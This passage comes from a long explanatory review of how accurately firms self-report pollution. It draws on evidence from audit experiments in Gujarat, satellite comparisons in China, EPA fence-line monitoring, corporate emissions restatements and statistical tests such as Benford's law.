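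The dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up, so the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be chance. These plants cleaned up most because the board was much more likely to penalise them. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. These results fit Harford's model, which predicts that better checks on reports will usually reduce pollution when fines rise steeply with the size of the violation.

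A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had records of violations and were also far above average on other pollutants.

About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, despite the threat of closure. Some had gone out of business or disputed that the rule applied to them. But the estimated fall in pollution was smaller among plants that filed, which suggests that, under the old system, especially dirty plants tended not to file and so were missing from the audits.

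### Whether the reform lasted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed permission from the High Court, which had created the scheme, and did not get it until 2015. The board then introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants began to pay a fixed fee. The reform was also to include double-checks of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

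In 2019, officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves and had not arranged for anyone to repeat the measurements at the plants. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. The board did keep random assignment. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice from a company that tracks regulations, describes the board's plan to allot auditors by "randomization" for 2020–21. But without backchecks, the board lost its most direct way to check the auditors' accuracy, and it never had evidence that random assignment and fixed fees would work without backchecks.

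India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined audit reports from 26 power stations, refineries, textile mills and other plants for 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, lists mismatches between the audit data and data from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. It doesn't show which source's figures were higher, and honest readings from different days can differ. CAG's main criticisms were that most of the audit reports omitted the total weight of pollution and that none were available to the public. It concluded that these failings defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

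Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the reform but did not adopt them. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. Under the same rules, an auditor's duties include audits assigned by a project's own developer, and it is unclear how this fits with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not mention the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid.

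### More inspections, chosen at random

A regulator can also inspect plants more often itself. According to J-PAL, the same economists tested this with the Gujarat board at 960 plants, at the same time as the audit experiment. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the board doubled its inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The board assigned the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not direct them at plants they suspected.

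The board became more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations. But Duflo and colleagues found that it became no more likely to identify extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit. Compliance rose only slightly.

This is probably because the board was already choosing its targets fairly well. When inspectors choose where to go themselves, half the plants receive less than one visit a year, while those that look dirtiest may receive ten. Most of the extra visits therefore went to plants that the board had less reason to suspect and would seldom punish heavily. In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group. In its summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the team calls the gains costly because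 the board had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

Duflo and colleagues also estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from simulations with a model of the board's behaviour, which uses some key numbers from the experiment. They find that the board nonetheless has poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

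Random checks thus seem to have worked better on auditors than on plants. An auditor who invents readings probably does so for several clients, so a check at any one of them can expose the habit, and in the second year the auditor could lose money for any inaccuracy. A random visit to a plant reveals only what that plant is doing, and the board usually wouldn't punish it severely. Random inspections are still useful for estimating how common violations are, because inspectors who visit only suspected plants will find a higher rate than exists across all plants.

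### Self-audits in Norway

The Gujarat experiments didn't test self-reports. Regulators can't randomly assign auditors under self-monitoring, because there are no outside auditors. They could still use backchecks and rewards for accuracy, but the separate evidence for those parts of the Gujarat package is only suggestive. The plants were also mostly small textile factories in two cities, and many were far over their limits. A large American chemical plant with a laboratory and a legal department might respond differently.

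Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed an experiment in which Norway's environmental regulator randomly assigned different kinds of checks to firms. The checks included on-site audits and self-audits, in which a firm examines its own compliance and reports the violations it finds. The on-site audits turned up more violations than the self-audits.

Random assignment matters because the regulator would otherwise tend to visit the firms it suspects, and would find more violations there even if every self-audit were honest. With random assignment, the inspected and self-auditing firms should have about the same number of violations on average, so a shortfall in the self-audits means that firms did not report some. The omissions may not be deliberate, since a trained inspector may notice a violation that an honest manager has overlooked. "Under-reporting",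 the term in Telle's published article, therefore fits the evidence better than "evasive reporting", the term in a 2012 draft.

Telle describes the experiment as small. It can therefore detect a large gap between self-audits and on-site audits, but can't estimate the size of that gap precisely. Norwegian firms may also not be typical of firms elsewhere.

The regulator also told some firms that it would audit more often. Telle reports that this announcement had no effect on compliance, but that an actual audit substantially improved a firm's compliance afterwards. In the simplest models of self-reporting, a credible warning should improve compliance because it raises the chance of detection. The firms may not have believed the warning, or the audits may have worked by teaching firms which rules they were breaking. If so, ignorance explains part of the earlier non-compliance.

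### Reminders and better targeting in the United States

Gray and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in the United States by Benami and co-authors (2023), in which holders of Clean Water Act permits received customised email reminders about their reports. The reminders significantly improved on-time filing through EPA's electronic system.

If an email is enough to make a plant file its report on time, the plant was probably disorganised rather than hiding something. A late American report is therefore weaker evidence of pollution than a missing audit in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants seem to have avoided audits on purpose. But this experiment measured whether reports were on time, not whether their figures were accurate.

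In the other test, on hazardous waste, Buchsbaum and co-authors (2024) used a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past data, to pick out facilities likely to be breaking the rules. Gray and colleagues write that in a national field test this raised the "hit rate", the share of inspections that find a violation, by almost 80%. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 inspections had found a violation before, about 54 would with the model's help.

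This supports the finding from Gujarat that inspections achieve more when regulators choose the targets well. It doesn't show whether firms' own reports became more accurate. Better targeting raises the risk of detection for the facilities the model selects but, if the number of inspections stays the same, lowers it for the rest. The rest may include some of the facilities that hide violations most successfully, because a model trained on known violations has little evidence about a plant that has never been caught.

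## Independent measurements compared with firms' own figures

Researchers can rarely repeat a measurement as closely as the Gujarat backchecks did. They usually check a firm's figures against satellite data, an air monitor at the plant's fence or past inspection records. These don't measure quite the same thing as the firm did, so some gaps come from that difference rather than from inaccurate reporting.

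### Inspected and uninspected months in Montevideo

Factories in Montevideo, Uruguay, send the city monthly figures for the oxygen demand of their wastewater. Caffera's *Effectiveness of the Enforcement of Industrial Emission Standards* covers 69 factories that produced about 90% of the city's industrial organic pollution between 1996 and 2001. The city, the national environment office and a private consortium all inspected these factories.

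Caffera compared each factory's pollution reports for months with an inspection with its reports for months without one. A factory that is honest only when an inspector has a sample should report more pollution in the inspected months. Caffera also had the inspectors' samples but did not compare them with the factories' reports. When an inspector takes a sample, the factory takes one too, and it probably reports that result for the month because laboratory tests are expensive. The two figures would then agree even if the factory understated its pollution for the rest of the year.

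| Inspecting body | Factories compared | Share reporting more when inspected | Average difference at those factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 69 | 41% | 33% |
| National office | 56 | 34% | 75% |
| Consortium | 67 | 33% | 38% |

Caffera concludes that more than a third of the factories seem to underreport, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. If inspections had no effect and reports varied from month to month, roughly half of the factories would report more in inspected months by chance, and fewer than half did. The last column doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it averages only the factories that reported more in inspected months. Caffera ran no significance tests, since most factories had few inspected months, and accepts that the comparison isn't definite evidence.

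The test can also miss underreporting. Inspectors said factories sometimes kept them waiting at the gate while staff cleaned up or diluted the discharge. A factory that did this could also report a low sample of its own for that month, and its figure could then agree with the inspectors' reading.

Many factories openly reported their own violations. About 41% of the reported figures were above the limit, even after allowing for a period when the city had relaxed it. The two governments imposed only 16 fines in those years, and the city's fines averaged $1,400, so most factories had little reason to hide violations.

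### Chinese smokestacks seen from orbit

Satellites can check a plant's emissions without warning its operator. From the end of 2013, China required thousands of large polluters to publish hourly readings from automatic smokestack monitors online. In July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most of the country and to 50 in "key regions", which are crowded, heavily polluted areas such as those around Beijing and Shanghai.

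Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, found that sulphur dioxide concentrations recorded by 256 plants' own monitors fell by 13.9% after the deadline for the tighter standards. They then averaged readings within 35 kilometres of each plant from a NASA satellite instrument that measures the sulphur dioxide in a column of air. This method works only if one plant dominates the area, so they used 35 plants that each had at least half of the coal-power capacity within that radius.

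| Isolated plants | Fall on the plants' monitors | Fall seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Outside the key regions | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| In the key regions | 50.9% | None |

(These percentages are really log points, which exaggerate large changes. The 50.9% is a fall of about 40% in ordinary terms.)

Across the whole group, the satellite showed only half the fall in sulphur dioxide that the plants' monitors recorded. That gap alone isn't suspicious, because the satellite also detects sulphur dioxide from nearby sources. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the satellite and the monitors showed almost identical falls outside the key regions, of about 27%. The monitors there seem to have recorded the change accurately.

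In the key regions, pollution from nearby factories is a less likely explanation. Monitors at those factories showed no rise that could have cancelled out the power plants' improvement, and leaving out the winter heating season made no difference. The data also had suspicious gaps, averaging 19 days, when plants stopped supplying readings and said their pollution controls weren't working properly. After the deadline, plants in the key regions reported much lower pollution when readings resumed. Repairing the controls would have the same effect, but plants elsewhere resumed with figures much like their old ones.

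Karplus and colleagues call manipulation "plausible", which seems about right. Plants could also have shifted work to dirtier boilers that had no monitors, which would be favourable sampling. The result for the key regions comes from only 190 monthly observations, equivalent to about seven plants. Plants there also disclosed some violations, since their own monitors showed them over the new limit about half the time just after the deadline.

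Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for breaking the limit, so concealment could pay even if discovery was certain.

Satellite measurements can also differ from reported figures for reasons other than misreporting. *Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* covers European plants from 2005 to 2015. Reported sulphur dioxide emissions fell clearly at most of them, while the same NASA instrument showed only a slight fall at some and no trend at others. The study's suggested explanations are the time of day when the satellite passes over and pollution from other sources.

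### Leaks that nobody measures

Many reports of air pollution contain estimates instead of measurements. The Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by EPA, collects figures from more than 21,000 American facilities. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the inventory's air figures with readings from EPA's pollution monitors. Plants had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had an odd pattern of first digits. A monitor in a town picks up chemicals from many sources, so this comparison is better at casting doubt on a reported trend than at showing which plants' figures are wrong.

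Plants often estimate their leaks with emission factors, which are standard figures for how much a given piece of equipment or process releases. As an invented example, suppose a chemical plant has 2,000 valves and the factor is 0.1 kilograms a day per valve. The plant would report 200 kilograms a day even if 20 of the valves had broken seals and leaked 50 kilograms a day each, which would make the true figure about 1,200. Scientific American reports that the EPA's own watchdog and other government auditors have warned for decades that the factors are unreliable.

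EPA required temporary air monitors around the edges of 20 plants and had the results in 2023. The plants were 11 chemical plants, five that make coke for the steel industry, and four iron and steel mills. EPA had also put the plants' own emissions estimates into a model of how wind spreads pollution, to predict concentrations at the monitors. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* (2025) compared the two sets of figures. In 36 of 37 comparisons, the monitors measured more pollution than the model had predicted.

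Some of the gaps were very large. Levels of benzene, which can cause blood cancers, were 37 times higher than predicted around U.S. Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania. At a Dow plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, vinyl chloride was 156 times the predicted level and ethylene dichloride 1,033 times.

These are ratios of concentrations in the air, so they don't show that Dow emitted 1,033 times what it reported. The wind model may be wrong, and the many factories near the Dow plant could have added to the readings. When the predicted concentration is tiny, even a modest error can produce a huge ratio. But errors in the wind model should go in both directions, and 36 of the 37 ratios went the same way. The plants' estimates were almost certainly too low in general, though the size of the error at each plant is uncertain.

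There is much less evidence that companies lie about their pollution. EPA told ProPublica that it had not determined the cause of the gap. Cary Secrest, who inspected industrial plants for EPA for 20 years, doubts that companies underestimate on purpose and thinks they can't produce accurate figures without measuring. A company can follow an approved method and still report far less pollution than it emits.

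A firm may prefer not to know how much it pollutes. U.S. Steel opposed a rule that would have made fence-line monitors permanent, and argued in its application for an exemption that finding and fixing leaks among thousands of valves would be costly and complex. An earlier rule has required oil refineries to monitor benzene at their fences. One refinery in New Mexico found benzene at more than 100 times the predicted level, cut it sharply over four years and met EPA's standard by 2022. In 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the newer rules, which covered more than 130 plants.

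Bad estimates can also be too high. ProPublica once began investigating what looked like flagrant pollution in the Toxics Release Inventory and found that the pollution had never happened.

Methane from oil and gas wells is another pollutant that escapes through scattered leaks. *Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) cites aerial surveys by Sherwin and co-authors (2024) that put emissions in six American regions at roughly three times the level in the federal government's national inventory. Because the comparison was with that inventory and not with company reports, the result is stronger evidence about standard estimation methods than about any company's honesty. The paper also cites work that puts emissions in Australia and Canada at about twice the reported level. The Australian researchers mainly blame emission factors based on how much a company produces rather than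 how much it leaks.

### Carbon figures checked against fuel bills

Carbon dioxide from burning fuel is easier to calculate, because a tonne of a given type of coal releases a fairly predictable amount. When Beijing launched a trial carbon market in 2013, it required about 400 organisations, from power stations to hospitals, to report their emissions. An outside verifier then checked each report against meter readings, coal invoices and energy bills, usually in a one-day visit.

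For 2012, the organisations' own figures differed from the verified ones by 17% on average. For 2014 and 2015, the difference was only 4%. In Hubei province, which started its own trial market in 2014, the difference was 6% in the first year and 5% in the second. The Hubei result covers only 63 of the market's initial 164 firms. Many of the others had not submitted their own figures, and the 63 that did may have been better organised.

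Beijing's rules make it possible to test whether firms misreported deliberately. Firms benefited from reporting high emissions for 2012, which helped determine how many free allowances they would receive, and low emissions from 2013, when they had to surrender allowances to cover their emissions. If they had misreported deliberately, errors in their favour should have persisted or grown as they learned the rules, but these errors shrank along with the others.

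The verifiers' notes also suggest carelessness. Reports contained an average of 3.7 mistakes for 2012 and 1.9 for 2015, mostly because there were fewer oversights and misunderstandings of the rules. A few reports gave figures up to 1,000 times too high, mainly because someone had mixed up the units.

Beijing assigned and paid the verifiers for the first three years. It then made firms choose and pay their own, an arrangement that had worked badly in Gujarat. There was no sign that firms switched to more lenient verifiers. However, the city also had experts grade every verification report and sent a second verifier to about a third of the firms. The evidence also covers only one year under the new arrangement.

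The verifiers checked each firm's arithmetic against the firm's own records and did not measure emissions at the chimney, so a forged coal invoice could have fooled them. The 4% gap is good evidence that Beijing's firms had learned to fill in the form correctly, but somewhat weaker evidence that the totals were right.

### Companies that correct themselves

Large American companies also publish totals for their greenhouse gas emissions, mostly by choice. In a November 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Lauren Cohen, Ethan Rouen and Kunal Sachdeva examined how often companies later changed these figures. The study covers 724 companies from the S&P 500 between 2010 and 2024. Companies altered 58% of the figures, usually upward, according to *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (Harvey, 2025).

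The study compares a company's figures with its own later figures, so it can't detect errors that the company never corrected. A careful company that rechecks its old numbers may therefore look worse than one that never does.

An earlier version by Cohen and Rouen (2025) covers 900 disclosures from 276 companies. The companies understated emissions by a total of 265 million tons, more than twice the amount they overstated. In another summary, Cohen and Rouen give a figure of more than 135 million tons, which may be the net understatement. They argue that the imbalance suggests at least some of the misstatements "are not errors".

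Firms may understate their pollution deliberately, but honest mistakes can also lean toward understatement. A company gathering data from hundreds of sites is more likely to forget one than to invent one. The errors in Beijing show how confused firms can be when they first do these calculations. But the American revision rate stayed about the same for a decade, when practice should have lowered it.

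Some other evidence also suggests that misreporting can be deliberate. The Foster School of Business' *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers* reports Carter Sampson and Shawn Shi's finding that a company's reported emissions often drop in the years after a climate scandal. They conclude that some companies manipulate their numbers instead of cutting emissions. *Emissions Restatements after the SEC’s Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025) studied voluntary filings with CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' environmental data, and found signs of both weak reporting systems and strategic motives.

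It is unclear how much outside checks help. Aobdia and colleagues find fewer upward corrections at companies that had paid an outside firm to review their figures (known as assurance). But *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations*, a preprint of the S&P 500 study, finds that assurance doesn't explain which figures companies revise. *Corporate Omissions* (2026) cites evidence that companies with assurance report higher emissions than those without. Reviewers may be finding missing emissions, or heavy emitters may be more likely to hire reviewers.

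These corrections also make recent progress harder to judge. Median reported operational emissions among companies in the Russell 3000, a broader American share index, fell 41% between 2021 and 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Emission Impossible* (2026). Companies have had the least time to correct the latest figures, so later corrections may reduce that fall.

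### Company totals and satellite estimates

Lepere and colleagues compared the total direct emissions that 279 companies worldwide reported for 2022 with estimates from Climate TRACE, a nonprofit project that combines satellite images with data from ground sensors.

| Company's figure compared with Climate TRACE | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% lower | 75 | 27% |
| Within 20% | 29 | 10% |
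| At least 20% higher | 175 | 63% |

The most common result was that a company reported more emissions than Climate TRACE could find. Climate TRACE identifies the owners of facilities in only 14 of about 80 industries, so it misses many of a company's sites, and a higher reported figure isn't evidence of unusual honesty. For the same reason, some companies whose figures seem to match Climate TRACE's may be underreporting.

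Lepere and colleagues concentrate on the 75 companies with low figures. The median gap in this group was 248% of the reported figure, so the estimate was about three and a half times what the company had reported. Thirty-three of the 75 were American energy companies, which fits the evidence on methane.

But Lepere and colleagues call the Climate TRACE figures "observed emissions", which is too strong. For oil and gas, Climate TRACE relies partly on engineering models, so the comparison is often between two estimates. One of the models includes emissions from the electricity a site uses and those embedded in its materials, which companies don't count as direct emissions. Lepere and colleagues also divide each site's emissions among its owners by their shares. Under a common accounting rule, the company that runs a site reports all the site's emissions and the other owners report none. A company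 with many minority stakes could follow that rule correctly and still appear to underreport.

These problems could account for some of the 75 cases, but the paper can't show how many. It suggests weak incentives as an explanation, since 28 of the 33 American energy companies had their headquarters in states with no emissions rules of their own, and it doesn't claim that the companies lied.

### Measured or estimated, required or voluntary

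The gaps between firms' figures and independent measurements range from 4% in Beijing to a thousandfold at a fence in Louisiana, and much of that variation comes from how firms produced their figures. Estimates work well when the chemistry is predictable and someone outside the firm can read the meter, as with carbon dioxide from fuel. Leaks are hard to estimate because a few broken parts can release more than all the working ones combined.

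Direct measurement removes most of the guesswork, but it can also produce a bad result that a firm wants to hide. The best evidence of concealment comes from places where someone measured the pollution and a strict limit applied, such as the plants in Gujarat and, less certainly, China's key regions. A chemical plant that relies on emission factors has less reason to lie, because the approved method may already understate its emissions.

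Requiring companies to report their emissions doesn't fix a bad method of estimating them. American plants had to report the emissions that ProPublica's comparison found to be badly underestimated. But a requirement does make it harder for the worst polluters to stay out of the data. *Corporate Omissions* warns that heavy emitters may withhold their figures when reporting is voluntary, and a satellite comparison of reported totals can't include a company that hasn't reported one.

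A little evidence suggests that compulsory reporting improves accuracy when money depends on the figures. Lepere and colleagues found 11 oil and gas companies whose reports roughly matched Climate TRACE's estimates, and eight of them were in countries with compulsory carbon markets. But the group is small, and those countries differ from Texas in many other ways. A better test would follow the same companies as they moved from voluntary to compulsory reporting.

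A 2023 California law requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to start reporting their emissions in 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 a year for those that fail to comply, according to Rouen and Cohen. But in 2025 the federal EPA proposed to stop requiring greenhouse gas reports from about 8,000 facilities, according to Eos' *EPA Proposes That Major Polluters No Longer Report Their Emissions*. It later postponed the deadline for the 2025 figures from March to October and said it planned to repeal the reporting programme by then, according to *EPA Further Moves to Bury Climate Pollution Data*, a statement from NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the change.

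American discharge monitoring reports are compulsory and mostly based on direct measurement, so errors in estimates of leaking gas are weak evidence of their accuracy. The closest evidence comes from older studies of reported pollution from American and Canadian industry, mainly pulp and paper mills. Caffera notes that every study that tested for underreporting concluded it was not a problem, but suspects the tests may have been too weak to find it.

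## Statistical signs of misreporting in the data

Without independent measurements, researchers can still look for signs of misreporting in the reports, such as unlikely patterns of digits or figures that change when an inspector visits. These tests cost little to run and can cover thousands of plants, but they can flag plants that report honestly and miss some that don't.

### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, far more figures begin with 1 than with 9. The physicist Frank Benford described this pattern in the 1930s. Benford's law gives the share of figures that should begin with each digit d:

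P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of figures should begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. The reason is easiest to see with a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate. It has to double to get from 10 to 20 but grow by only 11% to get from 90 to 100, so it spends much longer on figures that begin with 1.

Suppose a badly run plant has a limit of 50 and gets 200 results between 10 and 100 that closely follow Benford's law. Sixteen of them are in the fifties. The manager changes 12 of these to figures in the forties and leaves the results of 60 or more unchanged.

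| First digit | Expected share | Expected number | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 60.2 | 60 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 35.2 | 35 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25.0 | 25 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 19.4 | 32 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 15.8 | 4 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 13.4 | 13 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 11.6 | 12 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 10.2 | 10 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 9.2 | 9 |

The usual test takes the gap between the reported and expected numbers for each digit, squares it, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the nine results. Here the total is about 17. Figures that follow the law would produce a total above 15.5 only 5% of the time, so this plant's figures fail the test. If the manager had changed 11 figures instead of 12, the total would have been 14.4 and they would have passed.

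### Honest failures and dishonest passes

Benford's law works best for figures that range widely, preferably over several powers of ten. A plant whose wastewater always has a pH between 6 and 9 will never report a pH that begins with 1, even if it reports honestly. The law predicts that fewer than three of the nine hypothetical results for Hampton's sewage works will begin with 1, but six do, because a plant that works properly tends to produce similar results from day to day.

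Passing a digit test proves little, because some kinds of cheating don't change the overall pattern of digits. If a manager cuts every figure by a fifth, the figures keep the same proportions to one another and still follow Benford's law. Dumas and Devine (2000), in *Detecting Evidence of Non-Compliance in Self-Reported Pollution Emissions Data*, proposed that environmental regulators adopt digit tests, which accounting firms were starting to use against financial fraud. They recognised this weakness, but argued that the tests would probably catch a firm that subtracted a fixed amount or lowered its figures to get under a threshold. Favourable sampling is also hard to catch with digit tests, since the figures are real measurements.

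### Digit tests on pollution reports

The main application to wastewater is *Applicability of Benford's Law to Compliance Assessment* (Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues, 2017), which used three years of reports from one American state. According to Beiglou's thesis, *Applicability of Data Driven Methods for Assessing Compliance of Wastewater Treatment Plants* (2016), the data covered 223 facilities and 96 measures, from ammonia to water temperature, and made up 4,095 sets of figures, each for one measure at one facility. Beiglou kept 690 sets after discarding those that had natural upper and lower bounds, covered too narrow a range, contained fewer than 21 figures or had the wrong general shape.

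Only 31% of those 690 sets passed the test. Even with a more lenient cut-off, 58% (about 400 sets) failed. The state knew of only one set that contained false data. Beiglou thought it highly unlikely that so many of the others were fraudulent. The published article concludes that Benford's law alone may not be reliable for judging a single pollutant at a single plant.

Longer sets fitted worse, although Beiglou expected them to fit better. About 41% of sets with 21 to 50 figures passed, compared with 6% of those with 500 to 1,000 and none of the nine with more than 1,000. Much of this is probably because the test's total rises with the number of figures, even when their proportions stay the same. With 2,000 figures in the same proportions as the table above, the total would be about 171. With 100, it would be about 8.5 and the plant would pass, so many of the short sets may have passed only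 because they were short.

Beiglou and colleagues still think the law may show which pollutants and types of plant are most likely to involve fraud, but their results give little support for this. Measures of bacteria passed most often (49%) and measures of solids least often (18%), but bacteria counts also varied over a much wider range, so the difference may have nothing to do with honesty.

Pooling figures from many firms gives a digit test more data. As Beiglou describes it, Dumas and Devine's study of air emissions in North Carolina found fewer of certain first digits than expected, a distortion that lowered the average reported figure by about 10%. Smaller firms may have under-reported to stay out of the highest category of emitters, which began at 100 tons a year. However, a firm that really cut its emissions from 105 tons to 95 would change the digits in the same way.

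In their study of the Toxics Release Inventory, De Marchi and Hamilton first checked that readings from EPA's own monitors followed Benford's law, then tested whether the plants' reported figures did too. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not. This is more suspicious given that the monitor readings did, although concentrations in the air and emissions from a plant need not have the same pattern.

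Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that facilities' lead figures fitted Benford's law better after EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead in 2001. Theory suggested that the figures would become less accurate, because more firms had to report and the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting apparently fell. Zahran and colleagues suggest that the new rule made firms invest in better record-keeping, and that growing public concern about lead may also have played a part. If so, much of the earlier inaccuracy was due to carelessness. However, a lower threshold can also improve the fit by itself, because adding small emitters widens the range of the figures.

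Newer methods combine several warning signs. The University of Oklahoma's *Using AI to Identify Fraudulent Environmental Reporting* describes a machine-learning tool developed with China's environment ministry, using 18 months of data from smokestack monitors at more than 7,000 factories. The tool looks for six features, including abnormally high or low pollution, long runs of zeros and missing data. Each can have an innocent cause, such as a shutdown for repairs, so the tool identifies likely cases of misreporting for inspectors to check.

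### Three tests of American water reports

The broadest statistical check on American discharge reports found no strong evidence of cheating. Jay Shimshack, then an economist at Tulane University, presented it at an EPA seminar in April 2012. The seminar notice, EPA's *The Accuracy of Self-Reported Pollution Data* (2012), describes three tests on extensive Clean Water Act data.

One test checked the digits in the reported figures against Benford's law. Another used the timing of inspections, since a plant that normally understates its discharges may report differently when an inspector has been there. The last compared plants' reports with the US Geological Survey's measurements of water quality. If the reports are accurate, a river should tend to be dirtier below a plant in months when the plant reports discharging more.

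Preliminary results from these tests "fail to uncover strong evidence of strategic misreporting". The combined results should carry more weight than a pass on any single test, because each test can catch cheating that another would miss. A manager who cuts every figure by a fifth passes the digit test, but an inspection may expose the fraud. One who dilutes the discharge whenever an inspector arrives can defeat the inspection test, but the waste still reaches the river on other days.

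The finding is weaker evidence about the worst plants. If 5% of plants understated their discharges by 30% and the rest reported accurately, the average report would be only 1.5% too low. Rivers also receive pollution from farms, streets and other plants, which would easily hide an error of that size. The notice gives no estimate of how much misreporting the tests could have missed.

Shimshack's results seem to have remained unpublished for years. Lopamudra Chakraborti, who worked on the project, still cited it as a "research project" in 2018. But the two had matched plants' reports to measurements from rivers downstream, and Chakraborti used the matched data to study a different question.

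### When states stopped watching the river

State agencies collect reports from plants and also measure river quality themselves. Around 2000, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia cut back their river monitoring. *A Natural Experiment on US Clean Water Act Monitoring and Compliance* (Chakraborti, 2018) studied 505 large plants in these states from 1990 to 2010 to see how they responded. Officials told Chakraborti that they had made the cuts to save money. If officials had instead chosen rivers where pollution was already changing, the comparison would be misleading.

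Chakraborti concludes that plants increased their discharges of oxygen-demanding waste by about 30%, relative to their limits, when states stopped or sharply reduced monitoring downstream. "Increased" is a little misleading, because in one of the main comparisons most of the gap came from improvement at plants on well-monitored rivers. Those plants cut their reported concentrations by about 29% after the change, while plants on rarely monitored rivers cut theirs by only about 4%.

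The 30% estimate also compares different plants with each other. When Chakraborti compared each plant with itself, reported concentrations were about 7% higher in years when the state had river data for only a quarter of the months, and about 13% higher where monitoring had fallen by half since the 1990s. These smaller estimates are more convincing because they account for lasting differences between plants.

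The plants reported all of these figures themselves. If plants had lied once they lost monitoring, their reported discharges should have fallen relative to other plants', but they rose. The reports therefore seem to reflect a real change in behaviour.

However, the plants had little to lose by reporting a 30% increase. Their reported concentrations averaged only about a third of their limits, so a typical plant would still have been well within the law. The study shows that reports can be informative when the truth is harmless to the firm, but it reveals much less about plants close to their limits.

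Chakraborti has since published an article on river monitoring and plants' pollution (2020), listed by Academic Tree. Chakraborti's 2021 article, listed by the economics database IDEAS, examines how that pollution affects water quality downstream, the relationship that Shimshack's river test relied on.

### Reports before and after inspections

*Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec* (Laplante and Rilstone, 1996) applies a more detailed version of the inspection test to Quebec's mills from 1985 to 1990. Whenever an inspector took a sample, the mill had to take one too. For 54 inspections, the study compares what the mill measured in front of the inspector with what it reported for the same month.

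For oxygen demand, the mills' average measurements with and without an inspector present differed by less than 0.5%. For suspended solids, the mills measured 24% more with an inspector present. Laplante and Rilstone conclude that neither result indicates systematic falsification, but their statistics support this much better for oxygen demand, where the margin of error was about 9% of the average report. For suspended solids, the margin was more than 200%, so the test could have missed very large underreporting.

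A mill could also have passed by cleaning up for the inspector and understating its discharge for the rest of the month, as some factories in Montevideo may have done. Laplante and Rilstone acknowledge that their measure is very simple, but they give other reasons to expect reasonably accurate reports. Officials who know a mill's technology and output can estimate its pollution, fraud is a serious crime, and unionised workers were quick to report wrongdoing to the regulator. Mills also admitted discharges above the legal standard in more than a third of the monthly reports.

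Past inspections lowered the mills' reported oxygen demand by about 7% in the simplest estimate and 28% in one that allows for how officials chose which mills to visit. Inspections also led mills to report more regularly. Thirteen of the 59 mills had often failed to send in their monthly figures. Those 13 filed 58% of their reports overall, but 88% in months after they had received at least one inspection. Larger mills tended to file more reports and get more inspections, but the effect remained after Laplante and Rilstone allowed for size.

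In the United States, plants seem to report more of their own violations after inspectors detect one. Helland (1998), in *The Enforcement of Pollution Control Laws*, found that a detected violation raised the probability of self-reporting by 9% one quarter later and 8% two quarters later. The sample was 57 pulp and paper plants between 1990 and 1993, according to *The empirical literature*, a survey of enforcement studies.

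Helland argues that firms disclose violations to show regulators they are willing to cooperate. A plant that has just lost the regulator's trust has more to gain from doing so. Another possibility is that a plant with one violation is likely to have others to report. In either case, a rise in reported violations after an inspection doesn't necessarily mean pollution has risen. Gray and colleagues found that when Ohio introduced its online reporting system, plants filed more complete reports and discharged less, yet reported more violations.

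### Cleaner air on every sixth day

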